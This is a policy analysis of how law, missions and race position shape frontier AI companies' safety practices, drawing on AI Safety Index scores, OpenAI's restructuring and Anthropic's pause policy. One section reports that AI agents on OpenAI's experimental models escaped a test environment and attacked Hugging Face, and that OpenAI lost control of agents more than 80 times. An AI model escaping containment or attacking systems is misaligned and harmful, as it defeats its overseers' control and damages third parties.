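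California's SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using a model inside the company (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The developer must follow its framework, review it every year, and publish and justify any important change within 30 days. Penalties reach $1 million per violation. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies.

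The think tank CSIS compared nine sets of rules in *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) and found that the New York and Illinois laws have much in common with California's. Their starting dates come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the date of the Illinois audits from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

China's national rules also require companies to keep records of where their training data came from and to make their models refuse certain requests. Fines can reach 50 million yuan or 5 percent of turnover, and regulators can suspend a service or have it removed from app stores. Technical standards are officially voluntary, but regulators use them to judge whether a company has met the binding rules. According to the Future of Life Institute, no binding national rule explicitly addresses frontier risks, such as a model that helps someone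 build a biological weapon. Shenzhen requires advance assessment of high-risk AI, but its rules don't apply to the models of Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

### Mistral's last place

The Future of Life Institute calls Mistral's result "European dissonance," because the EU leads in AI safety regulation and its top AI company came last. This looks like good evidence that law makes little difference.

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Anthropic and OpenAI have the same European duties as Mistral, as well as duties under California law. Mistral may be exempt from most of the California duties. It has less revenue than its American rivals, according to The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (2026), and may fall below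 the $500 million threshold. Mistral, which has the lowest score, could therefore have fewer legal safety duties than the company with the highest score.

The panel's evidence also ended in June 2026, two months before the Commission could fine anyone. Under the Code, the full safety framework goes to the AI Office and the public sees at most a summary, so Mistral may have given regulators documents that the graders never saw. That might explain its F in safety frameworks, but it doesn't explain its F in current harms, a domain that includes outside tests of the models.

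Mistral's result is therefore weak evidence about European law in general, but it suggests that ten months of legal duties without fines were not enough to make a company publish a safety framework.

### Differences between regions and within them

The five American-owned companies average 1.78 points in the index, the three Chinese companies average 0.74, and Mistral scores 0.33. Home region accounts for 53 percent of the variance in the nine scores, though sorting the companies at random into groups of five, three and one would account for 25 percent on average.

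Almost all the remaining variance, 45 percent of the total, is among the American-owned companies, whose scores range from Anthropic's 2.66 to xAI's 0.65. The three Chinese companies' scores are much closer together, from 0.88 to 0.47.

The institute concludes that inadequate safety is a global problem, since one company from each region (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) received an F. That is fair about the worst companies, but Mistral is the only European company in the index, so its grade can't show whether European developers generally do badly.

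### What Chinese law seems to change

The reviewers wrote that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than "independent safety leadership." On this view, these companies do little more than the state expects, so they should do best on the matters that Chinese law covers.

Their domain grades, converted to approximate numbers as before, fit this fairly well.

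| Domain | American-owned average | Chinese average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.78 | 0.00 | 1.78 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.94 | 0.47 | 1.47 |
| Governance | 1.60 | 0.23 | 1.37 |
| Information sharing | 2.20 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| Existential safety | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Current harms | 1.48 | 1.37 | 0.11 |

The American lead almost disappears in the current harms category, which covers watermarking and whether models refuse harmful requests. Chinese law has binding rules on both. The lead is largest in risk assessment, which mostly covers testing for catastrophic dangers. China has only drafts and policy guidance in that area.

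However, the same pattern could arise because the current harms domain depends less on published documents than the other domains do. A Chinese company may give a regulator the kind of information that an American company would publish. The institute notes that voluntary commitments are common in the United States, while Chinese companies often adapt early to draft laws and government standards.

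Language could lower foreign scores too. An English-speaking researcher can easily overlook a safety document that exists only in Chinese, and a translated policy may sound vaguer than the original. Graders may also recognize good practice more easily in a familiar form, such as a safety framework with numbered capability levels. Of the seven experts, six work in North America or Britain, one (Yi Zeng) works in Beijing, and none works in the EU.

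To reduce such bias, the institute applied the same search procedures to every company and gave the panel a summary of Chinese law for each domain. The summary helps experts understand what a security assessment is, but they still can't see the results of one that a company filed privately.

Z.ai is a useful check because it answered the institute's survey, which gave it a chance to describe unpublished work, and it still got an F in risk assessment. The bias would also have to lower Chinese companies' scores by a full point to explain the whole gap between the Chinese and American averages. If it lowered each score by half a point, correcting for it would put Z.ai at 1.38 and Alibaba at 1.37, just ahead of Meta but still well behind Google DeepMind.

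### When the frameworks appeared

Comparing each company with its own past avoids some of these problems. A legal duty can't have caused a framework that a company published before the duty existed, although the company may have expected the duty.

| Date | Framework | Commitment or law |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, first version | |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, first version | |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind, first version | Seoul commitments, a few days later |
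| February 2025 | Meta, first version; xAI, draft | Deadline set in Seoul |
| April 15, 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | |
| May 14, 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | |
| July 14, 2025 | Meta, version 1.1 | |
| August 2, 2025 | | EU duties begin |
| August 20, 2025 | xAI, full version | |
| September 22, 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | |
| September 29, 2025 | | California enacts SB 53 |
| December 19, 2025 | Anthropic, separate compliance framework | |
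| January 1, 2026 | | SB 53 takes effect |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3 | |
| April 7, 2026 | Meta, new framework | |
| April 17, 2026 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | |
| April 29, 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.2 | |
| May 28, 2026 | OpenAI, separate compliance framework | |
| August 2, 2026 | | EU can impose fines |

Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks at least 19 months before any of these duties applied. But companies could already see regulation coming. According to CSIS, in 2023 the EU was rushing to add generative models to its AI Act, and OpenAI was publicly calling for powerful models to require a license. Companies may have written some of the early frameworks to prepare for rules they expected.

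But Meta could expect the same rules and waited until 2025, so expecting regulation can't fully explain who went first. Possible explanations for the difference include a safety mission and Meta's reliance on open models at the time.

The Seoul promise probably explains the timing of Meta's and xAI's first frameworks better than any law does. Both appeared in the month of the promise's deadline, about half a year before the EU duties began. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report* that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled during 2025. But the promise carried no penalty, and some companies did not keep it. METR counts twenty companies that eventually made the promise and only twelve with a framework in December 2025. Mistral had made the promise but had not published a framework.

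Later revisions seem to cluster around the dates when laws were enacted or took effect. Meta revised its framework 19 days before the EU duties began, and xAI finished its own 18 days after. Google DeepMind released version 3.0 of its framework a week before California enacted SB 53. The Future of Life Institute also links the fuller frameworks to the approaching deadlines.

This clustering is weaker evidence than it looks. The table lists eleven revisions and new frameworks from April 15, 2025 to May 28, 2026. Four of them (36 percent) fall within three weeks of the EU start date, the signing of SB 53 or the day SB 53 took effect. Those three windows cover 129 of the 409 days (32 percent), so randomly chosen dates would fall inside them almost as often. Companies revise their frameworks often, and there are now enough legal deadlines that some revisions will fall near one by chance.

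### Legal definitions in the frameworks

The content of companies' additions to their frameworks is better evidence of a law's effect than the timing. If a law caused a change, the new text should include things that the law requires and that the company had previously left out.

Anthropic's compliance framework is the clearest case. Anthropic wrote it for SB 53 and kept its older policy as a separate, voluntary document. The framework covers dangers that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which almost exactly matches California's definition of catastrophic risk. The voluntary policy covers more extreme events, such as threats to human existence.

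Anthropic's announcement in December 2025 listed cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage and loss of control. By March 2026 its compliance framework also covered harmful manipulation. The EU Code includes manipulation but California's definition doesn't, so Anthropic probably added it because of European law. Although Anthropic has the strongest safety brand, it evidently didn't cover everything regulators wanted before they asked for it.

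OpenAI made a similar division, designing its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet baseline legal requirements in California and the EU and keeping its older Preparedness Framework for its wider approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The older document defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At both companies, the law extended the written rules to smaller disasters than the voluntary policy was meant to prevent.

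xAI's framework of August 2025 defines a catastrophic event as more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. No American state had such a law in force yet, but CSIS found that current state bills use thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths and $1 billion. The resemblance suggests that xAI borrowed from draft legislation.

It is less clear whether the law led Meta to change its framework. In December 2025, METR listed only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons among the dangers the framework covered. The April 2026 version added loss of control, which California and EU rules both cover. By then, Meta also had new AI leadership and was about to launch Muse Spark. The law and these changes at Meta could both explain the addition, because California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it launches a new frontier model.

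### Laws that copied the companies

Companies also influence the laws. SB 53 states that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. CSIS found that the bills that became law were modest and resembled what companies were already doing. Stricter proposals failed, including one that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely.

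Anthropic published the first framework, so its practice may have shaped the rules that Meta and xAI now have to follow. If Anthropic wrote that framework because of its safety mission, part of the law's effect on other companies comes indirectly from the mission. A comparison of companies under the same law would not measure that effect.

The laws add to voluntary practice. A company can drop a voluntary policy whenever it likes, as several did with their promises to pause. SB 53 requires the companies it covers to have a framework, which they can rewrite, and bars them from misleading the public about whether they follow it. This sets a minimum standard and makes their frameworks more alike, since all of them must address the same topics.

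### Different practice under the same laws

The five American-owned companies are the best group for finding differences in safety behavior that law does not explain. Brookings names four of them among the companies SB 53 covers. xAI is probably covered too, because the law counts affiliates' revenue and SpaceX now owns xAI.

Among these five, Anthropic and OpenAI lead the other three by an average of 1.14 points. The gap was 1.54 points with all nine companies, so leaving out the foreign ones removes about a quarter of it. The companies with closed flagship models were these five and Alibaba, so this quarter overlaps with the share that closed weights seemed to explain, and adding the two would count most of the effect twice.

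The differences are clear in the safety frameworks. SB 53 requires a company to describe its thresholds and internal governance, but it doesn't specify how strict the thresholds must be or who should be able to stop a release. Anthropic, which got a B-, has an executive responsible for its framework. At OpenAI, which got a C+, leaders can override the internal safety group. Meta got a C-, and its framework doesn't give the board power over release decisions. xAI got a D. Its framework doesn't name a decision-maker, and the reviewers called its thresholds "effectively non-binding."

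A company can probably comply with SB 53 and still have a weak framework, so the law can't explain why some companies wrote better ones. Their missions might explain the difference, but so might their size, customers or competitive position.

The Illinois audits will offer a cleaner test of the effect of law. Anthropic's framework already commits it to third-party audits, while the panel found no audit mechanism at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. If those three introduce audits only when Illinois requires them in 2028, the law will be the obvious reason. It would be a much weaker explanation for Anthropic's commitment, which was made before the law was enacted.

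## OpenAI before and after its mission changed

The five American-owned developers behave differently under much the same laws, but they also differ in age, founders, products and money. Comparing one company with itself over time, as with Meta's change of policy on model weights, avoids many of those differences. OpenAI suits this comparison because it began as a nonprofit, then built a business and reworded its mission. If the mission made OpenAI more careful, its safety practices should have got worse as the mission weakened.

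### What the comparison holds fixed

OpenAI's founding year, home country and original charter are the same in every year. Suppose a company's safety score at time t is

Y(t) = a + b(t) + d × M(t)

Here a is everything fixed about the company, M(t) is the strength of its mission, d is the effect of the mission, and b(t) is everything else that changes over time. Subtracting an earlier score from a later one removes a and leaves d times the change in M, plus the change in b.

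Much besides the mission changed at OpenAI. ChatGPT turned a research laboratory into a consumer business, its models became far more capable, new rivals appeared, and California and the EU passed laws. The company's need for money is the hardest factor to separate from the mission, because it also helped to change the mission. In late 2024 investors gave OpenAI $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless it restructured, according to Gioino's *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (2026). A company that needs investors this badly might cut corners on safety even if its mission had not changed.

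The comparison also can't measure the effect of OpenAI's founding, since the founders' intentions in 2015 are part of its history both before and after the change. Only the mission's wording and legal force changed. The comparison can therefore address only the narrower question of whether a company behaves more safely while its mission stays in force.

### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

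| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 2015 | The founders set up OpenAI as a nonprofit |
| 2019 | OpenAI creates a subsidiary that can pay investors a limited profit |
| November 2023 | The board fires Sam Altman, who returns within five days |
| December 2024 | OpenAI proposes to free the business from the nonprofit's control |
| May 2025 | OpenAI gives up that part of the plan |
| October 2025 | The business becomes a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit still controls |

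Investors in OpenAI's 2019 subsidiary could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion over time. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (Murray and Andhov, 2026) reports that the nonprofit kept formal control, but the subsidiary made the decisions in practice.

The nonprofit's board used its power to fire Altman in November 2023, saying it had lost confidence in his candor. Microsoft and OpenAI's employees pressed for his return, and within five days he was reinstated and most of the board had left. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a Harvard Law Review article, treats the episode as a sign that OpenAI had already drifted from its initial commitments. The article calls this "amoral drift," a term from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who predict that market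 pressure and weak legal safeguards gradually eliminate a company's social purpose.

The crisis is good evidence that the board couldn't enforce its decisions against OpenAI's investors and employees, but weaker evidence about safety. The board's stated complaint was about candor rather than a dangerous model, so it isn't obvious that OpenAI would have behaved more safely if the board had won. OpenAI published its first safety framework the following month, although its staff had presumably started writing it before the crisis.

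After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26 percent of the new corporation, Microsoft held 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. The foundation controls the corporation despite its minority stake, because it alone can appoint and remove directors.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have fought the plan in court. They agreed not to, in return for conditions that JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* and Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describe:

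- The corporation must put public safety and security ahead of shareholders' interests.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors must not sit on the corporation's board, and one of them must chair the foundation's Safety and Security Committee.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes in its governance.

The committee can also stop a product's release, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. Not For Private Gain (2026), the coalition that had opposed the original plan, counts 20 concessions. The most important, in its view, is that directors may consider only the mission when making decisions about safety and security.

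These conditions make it hard to say whether OpenAI's mission became weaker or stronger in October 2025. Investors gained shares with no cap on profits, which gives the company more reason to pursue profit. But OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation didn't mention safety, and its directors now have a specific duty to put safety first. A researcher who thinks this duty influences OpenAI more than the profit incentive does should expect its safety practices to have improved.

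### Six versions of the mission

Nonprofits describe their mission in yearly tax filings, and OpenAI has made nine. The texts Gioino reprints contain six versions of OpenAI's mission, and so five changes, although the number in her headline is six.

| Tax years | What the mission said about safety | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Help the world "build safe AI technology" | |
| 2018–2019 | Same | Drops a promise to share plans openly |
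| 2020 | Same | Small edits |
| 2021 | "Responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | Makes building general-purpose AI the mission |
| 2022–2023 | Adds that the AI should be one that "safely benefits humanity" | |
| 2024 | Nothing | Drops "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |

OpenAI added "safely" to its mission statement only in the filing for 2022, the year it launched ChatGPT, so its written commitment to safety was strongest just as its business took off. It then removed all the safety language at once in its filing for 2024, which came out in November 2025.

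Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts professor who noticed the deletion, wrote that OpenAI was putting profits ahead of safety and warned that the new wording would make it hard to hold the boards accountable. The deletion alone is fairly weak evidence that OpenAI was putting profits first. Under its old structure, OpenAI already used the shorter mission elsewhere, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The attorneys general's conditions partly address his concern about accountability, since they bind the directors more directly than a mission statement on a tax form.

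### The question the jury left open

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and left its board three years later, sued the company in 2024. He argued that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had broken a charitable trust by turning the nonprofit into a business. He wanted the court to undo the for-profit structure and send $150 billion in damages to charity.

On May 18, 2026, nine jurors took about two hours to decide that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had breached its mission. Musk has said he will appeal, though Murray and Andhov expect the appeal court to consider only the deadline.

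The verdict is some evidence of when the mission changed. If Musk sued too late in 2024, he must have been able to learn of his grounds for complaint by about 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Anyone who accepts his complaint should therefore look for a decline in safety practice around 2019 rather than 2025, but no edition of the AI Safety Index goes back that far.

### What OpenAI did about risk

OpenAI replaced its first safety framework in April 2025, six months before the restructuring. The index panel had graded the first version D-. By July 2025 OpenAI had a C in this domain, and the Future of Life Institute credited it with a more robust approach to managing risk. The grade rose to a C+ in December and stayed there. In 2026, one reviewer objected that the updated framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements in response to competitors.

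OpenAI's outside testing expanded between 2024 and 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) reports that OpenAI gave Apollo Research and METR several weeks in 2024 to test its o1-preview model for deception and the ability to act on its own, and published their results in the model's system card (OpenAI's name for a model card). In 2026 OpenAI used a wider range of testers, but it paid some of them, and they finished only after the model had been widely used inside the company. These records can't show whether testers now get less time, because the 2024 record gives the length of the testing and the 2026 record gives its timing.

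OpenAI did drop one valuable kind of test, trials with people on biological risk, before it restructured. In 2024, 44 experts with doctorates compared o1-preview's answers to biological risk questions with answers from human specialists, and six biologists worked with the model for a week. By July 2025, Anthropic was the only company in the index running such trials. Anthropic, the company with the strongest safety brand, had also stopped by December.

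Other improvements had little to do with the mission. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy only after journalists revealed that it had made departing employees sign restrictive non-disparagement agreements. In 2024 it had no bug bounty for flaws in its models. It has since added one, but Google DeepMind and Anthropic already had theirs.

### OpenAI's grades in four editions

The index gives these overall scores:

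| Edition | Evidence up to | Indicators | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | November 27, 2024 | 42 | 1.32 | 1.55 | 2.13 |
| July 2025 | June 24, 2025 | 33 | 2.10 | 1.76 | 2.64 |
| December 2025 | November 8, 2025 | 35 | 2.31 | 2.08 | 2.67 |
| July 2026 | June 3, 2026 | 37 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 2.66 |

OpenAI gained almost a full point during 2025, the year its mission lost its safety wording, and then slipped by 0.03. At face value, this is the opposite of what should happen if the mission was keeping the company careful. The slip cost OpenAI a letter grade in the scorecard, from C+ to C, but only because 2.28 falls just below the C+ threshold of 2.3. (The institute's own text still gives it a C+.)

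Changes in the index make this interpretation less certain. OpenAI refused to take part in the 2024 survey, and the institute penalized it by a third of a letter grade in one domain. The penalty directly lowered OpenAI's overall score by only about 0.06 points (1/3 × 1/6), but answering the survey in 2025 could also have raised its score without any change in how it handled risk.

The 2024 edition also had a separate indicator for the company's mission statement, but later editions dropped it. This made the index less sensitive to the wording of missions shortly before OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its own.

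OpenAI's governance grade rose from C- in July 2025 to C+ in December, right after the restructuring. The Future of Life Institute reported that the reviewers preferred a public benefit corporation to a purely for-profit one, despite criticism of the new structure. But the July grade was for a company controlled by a nonprofit, so this preference doesn't explain the rise.

A change in the indicators probably explains the changes in governance grades. Between July and December 2025, the institute moved lobbying on AI safety laws from the governance domain to information sharing. The 2024 panel had criticized OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for lobbying against such laws. After the move, those three companies' governance grades rose and the other four companies' grades fell. If three of the seven had risen at random, the chance of it being these three would have been 1 in 35. The pattern is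 visible only in hindsight, but it fits the change in the index much better than it fits seven simultaneous changes in governance.

The last two editions are the most alike, with 35 shared indicators and two new ones. However, the December edition only covered evidence up to 11 days after the restructuring, so the panel could see OpenAI's new structure but almost nothing the company had done under it.

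### Subtracting the rivals' changes

If the index became more generous, or new laws pushed every company to publish more, OpenAI's rivals should have gained points too. A difference-in-differences estimate allows for this by subtracting the rivals' change from OpenAI's:

(OpenAI after − OpenAI before) − (rivals after − rivals before)

This removes b from the earlier formula, as long as b changed equally for all the developers being compared. Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the natural comparison because both compete with OpenAI at the frontier and neither restructured in October 2025.

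| Period | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | OpenAI minus the rivals' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to July 2025 | +0.78 | +0.21 | +0.51 | +0.42 |
| July 2025 to December 2025 | +0.21 | +0.32 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| December 2025 to July 2026 | −0.03 | −0.07 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| July 2025 to July 2026 | +0.18 | +0.25 | +0.02 | +0.05 |

The bottom row covers the year around the restructuring. OpenAI gained 0.18 points and its rivals gained 0.135 on average, so the estimated effect is about +0.05. That is practically nothing, since one expert changing a single grade could move a score by about as much. The estimate is also negative against Google DeepMind alone (−0.07) but positive against Anthropic alone (+0.16). OpenAI's change lies between theirs, as one might expect if the restructuring had made no difference.

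The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that OpenAI's score would have changed as much as its rivals' if it hadn't restructured. The top row casts doubt on this assumption, since OpenAI gained 0.42 points on its rivals in the seven months before July 2025. OpenAI probably wouldn't have kept gaining at that pace even without the restructuring, because another year of it would have raised its score to about 2.96, well above Anthropic's 2.66. Much of the early gain also probably came from things OpenAI could do only once, such as starting to answer the survey. This weakens the argument that OpenAI was catching up until the restructuring stopped it.

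July 2025 is also an imperfect "before" because OpenAI had announced its plans seven months earlier. California had been investigating them since about April 2024, judging by the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). OpenAI therefore had a strong reason to look careful while officials decided whether to take it to court. Its score stopped rising after they approved the plan, but Google DeepMind's score fell slightly more without any such approval.

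Finally, the rivals may have been reacting to OpenAI. The panel found that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also weakened their promises to pause. If competition with OpenAI led them to do this, subtracting their change from OpenAI's would understate the harm from its change of mission.

### The Hugging Face attack

The most serious evidence about OpenAI's recent conduct came too late for the index. In July 2026, AI agents running on its experimental models escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California sued OpenAI in November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state says about 700 agents took part over two and a half days. It also says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although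 it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. It alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs of escaping agents and learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. OpenAI can still contest these allegations in court. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports.

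If the allegations are true, they are better evidence of OpenAI's safety practice than a few hundredths of a point on a scorecard. But they don't show that the weaker mission was to blame. The agents of 2026 are much more capable than those of 2024, so the number of escapes might have risen at any company that tested them. Pusateri's defense is a rough difference-in-differences argument, because it implies that OpenAI's rivals had the same trouble without the same restructuring. Testing it would require counts of similar incidents at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Public disclosures won't be enough if OpenAI really left out two thirds of its own incidents.

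The attack also shows a limit of the attorneys general's conditions. A committee's power to stop a product's release doesn't by itself prevent an accident during earlier testing.

### Whether the new structure serves the mission

OpenAI says that its goal is still to benefit humanity and that only "the words and approach" have changed. It says the corporation must advance the mission and consider all stakeholders, so its mission and its commercial success advance together. The restructuring left the foundation with a stake worth about $130 billion in October 2025, and the foundation had $167 billion by December 2026, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which relays a New York Times report. The foundation has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to technical work to make society more resilient to AI.

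This could do a lot of good, but it is mostly a reason to think OpenAI's profits will benefit the public. It doesn't show that OpenAI will test its models more carefully, and a foundation whose wealth depends on the company's share price may be reluctant to delay a profitable release.

Critics doubt that the foundation will ever use its power over the company. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that its control "is illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. The board did try to assert itself in 2023 but failed, which arguably supports his view more than if it had never tried. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, points out that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the corporation's board. The second director to serve only the foundation, the AI safety researcher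 Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The nine who sit on both boards must ignore shareholders' interests in decisions about safety but consider them in almost all others.

Legal structure may matter less than either side assumes. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compared Google, an ordinary for-profit company, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and concluded that all three ultimately resolve conflicts between mission and money in favor of money. If so, OpenAI's mission already had little influence by October 2025, which would explain why the company's scores barely moved relative to its rivals'. A more hopeful explanation is that the attorneys general's conditions replaced some of the protection that the old structure provided. The events of 2023 favor Lévesque's explanation, because the old structure gave the board clear authority over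 Altman, yet he returned within a week of being fired.

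## Pauses promised and pauses taken: the effect of race position

OpenAI's safety scores moved much like those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind even after it rewrote its mission. All three companies are near the front of the race to build the most capable AI, and that position may influence their caution more than their founders' stated missions do. Pauses are a useful test of this because a company that stops training or holds back a model gives its rivals time to catch up.

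### What a lead buys

A developer three months ahead of its closest rival can hold back a model for six weeks to fix a safeguard and still release first. If it is only two weeks ahead, the same delay puts it four weeks behind. The rival would also lose ground by waiting, so neither waits. If both waited six weeks, the gap would still be two weeks and both would have better safeguards. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by refusing to cooperate but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

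*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

Leading companies are also the first to develop models with dangerous capabilities. A company whose models can't yet break into computer systems has no reason to pause because of that danger. By the time its models can, the leaders may have published safeguards, and holding back another such model would prevent less harm. Leaders therefore have more occasions to show restraint, and more accidents, than companies that have never had to decide whether to pause.

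If restraint depends on race position, a company would be most careful when it has a comfortable lead and would loosen its rules as rivals close in, whatever its founders wanted. A company restrained by its mission would sometimes wait even when it could lose its place in the race.

Anthropic's mission complicates this test because the "race to the top," in which rivals copy a safety-minded leader, gives the company a reason to want a lead. Amodei (2026) admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

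### Capability and safety scores

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, in this case the nine companies' order on the AI Safety Index and their order by capability:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of companies and d is the difference between a company's two ranks. The result is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

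The exact correlation depends on the capability index and the month, since a big release can change the order, but a few assumptions put limits on it. Suppose that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had the three highest safety scores, also had the three most capable sets of models in mid-2026, in any order. The correlation is then lowest if the capability order reverses the safety order both within the top three and within the other six. In that case the squared rank differences add up to 8 + 70 = 78, so ρ = 1 − 468/720 = 0.35. If the order within each group is random, ρ averages 0.68. More capable companies therefore tend to have better safety scores, probably by a wide margin.

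Among the three leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI average 2.47 points and Google DeepMind has 2.01, a gap of 0.46. Across all nine companies, the gap was 1.54, so holding race position fixed removes about 70 percent of it. Holding weight policy or home country fixed removed only a fifth to a quarter.

This estimate depends on one company, Google DeepMind, whose safety label is disputed. Being ahead in the race also brings in money, which pays for testers and policy staff. If the mission helped Anthropic reach the frontier, the comparison also removes part of the mission's effect.

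xAI is more informative, because its position and its founder's motives predict different grades. Musk's fears about AI give it some claim to a safety founding, but it trails the leaders and got an F. Its position fits that grade better.

### The promise of 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework, defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that get stricter as models get more dangerous. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with its safety procedures. Three years later, Senator Bernie Sanders quoted these words back to the company in a letter that Mowshowitz reprints in *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

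Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the promise had an exception from the start. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The exception in the second version, of October 2024, was much broader. It applied if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The promise therefore depended on competitors for 16 months before Anthropic dropped it. But the exception was in a footnote, and many people thought the promise was binding.

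Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026.

| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Stop training and release if the required safeguards aren't ready | No such promise |
| Future safeguards | Specified for two levels beyond current models | Specified for the next level only |
| Protecting model weights from theft by governments | Anthropic's own commitment | A recommendation to the whole industry |
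| AI that automates AI research | Written case that risks are acceptable once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | Higher threshold, and no commitment to write such a case |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Adds Risk Reports every three to six months, which also cover riskier internal models |
| Plans | Broad standards for later levels | A public roadmap of specific but non-binding goals |
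| Rivals with better safeguards | No general promise to match them | A significant effort to match them if the cost is comparable |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including those meant to stop people from using Claude to make chemical or biological weapons. The biggest change was to the starting point for future safeguards. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals did less. Now it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The terms of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) therefore make restraint depend on race position, and the policy has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

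The policy is also easy to change. By July 8, Anthropic had revised version 3 four times.

### The collective-action argument

Anthropic's main defense is that the danger from AI depends on what every frontier developer does. If it stopped alone, it argues, less responsible companies could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

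Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He concedes that people could easily think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. But he points out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments.

His other argument is that the old policy put Anthropic under "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had could oblige the company to build very expensive safeguards or to pause. Gallagher reports that Karnofsky doesn't believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

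Williams and Freund were somewhat negative about the change at first but became more positive. They think it is better for a company to be honest about a promise than to leave one in place that it won't follow. They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible signal of danger, and a Risk Report that calls the risk unacceptable wouldn't cause the same alarm if Anthropic released the model anyway. They also argue that a company that sees collective action as the problem should push harder for regulation, and that Anthropic could have made some modest unconditional promises, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals.

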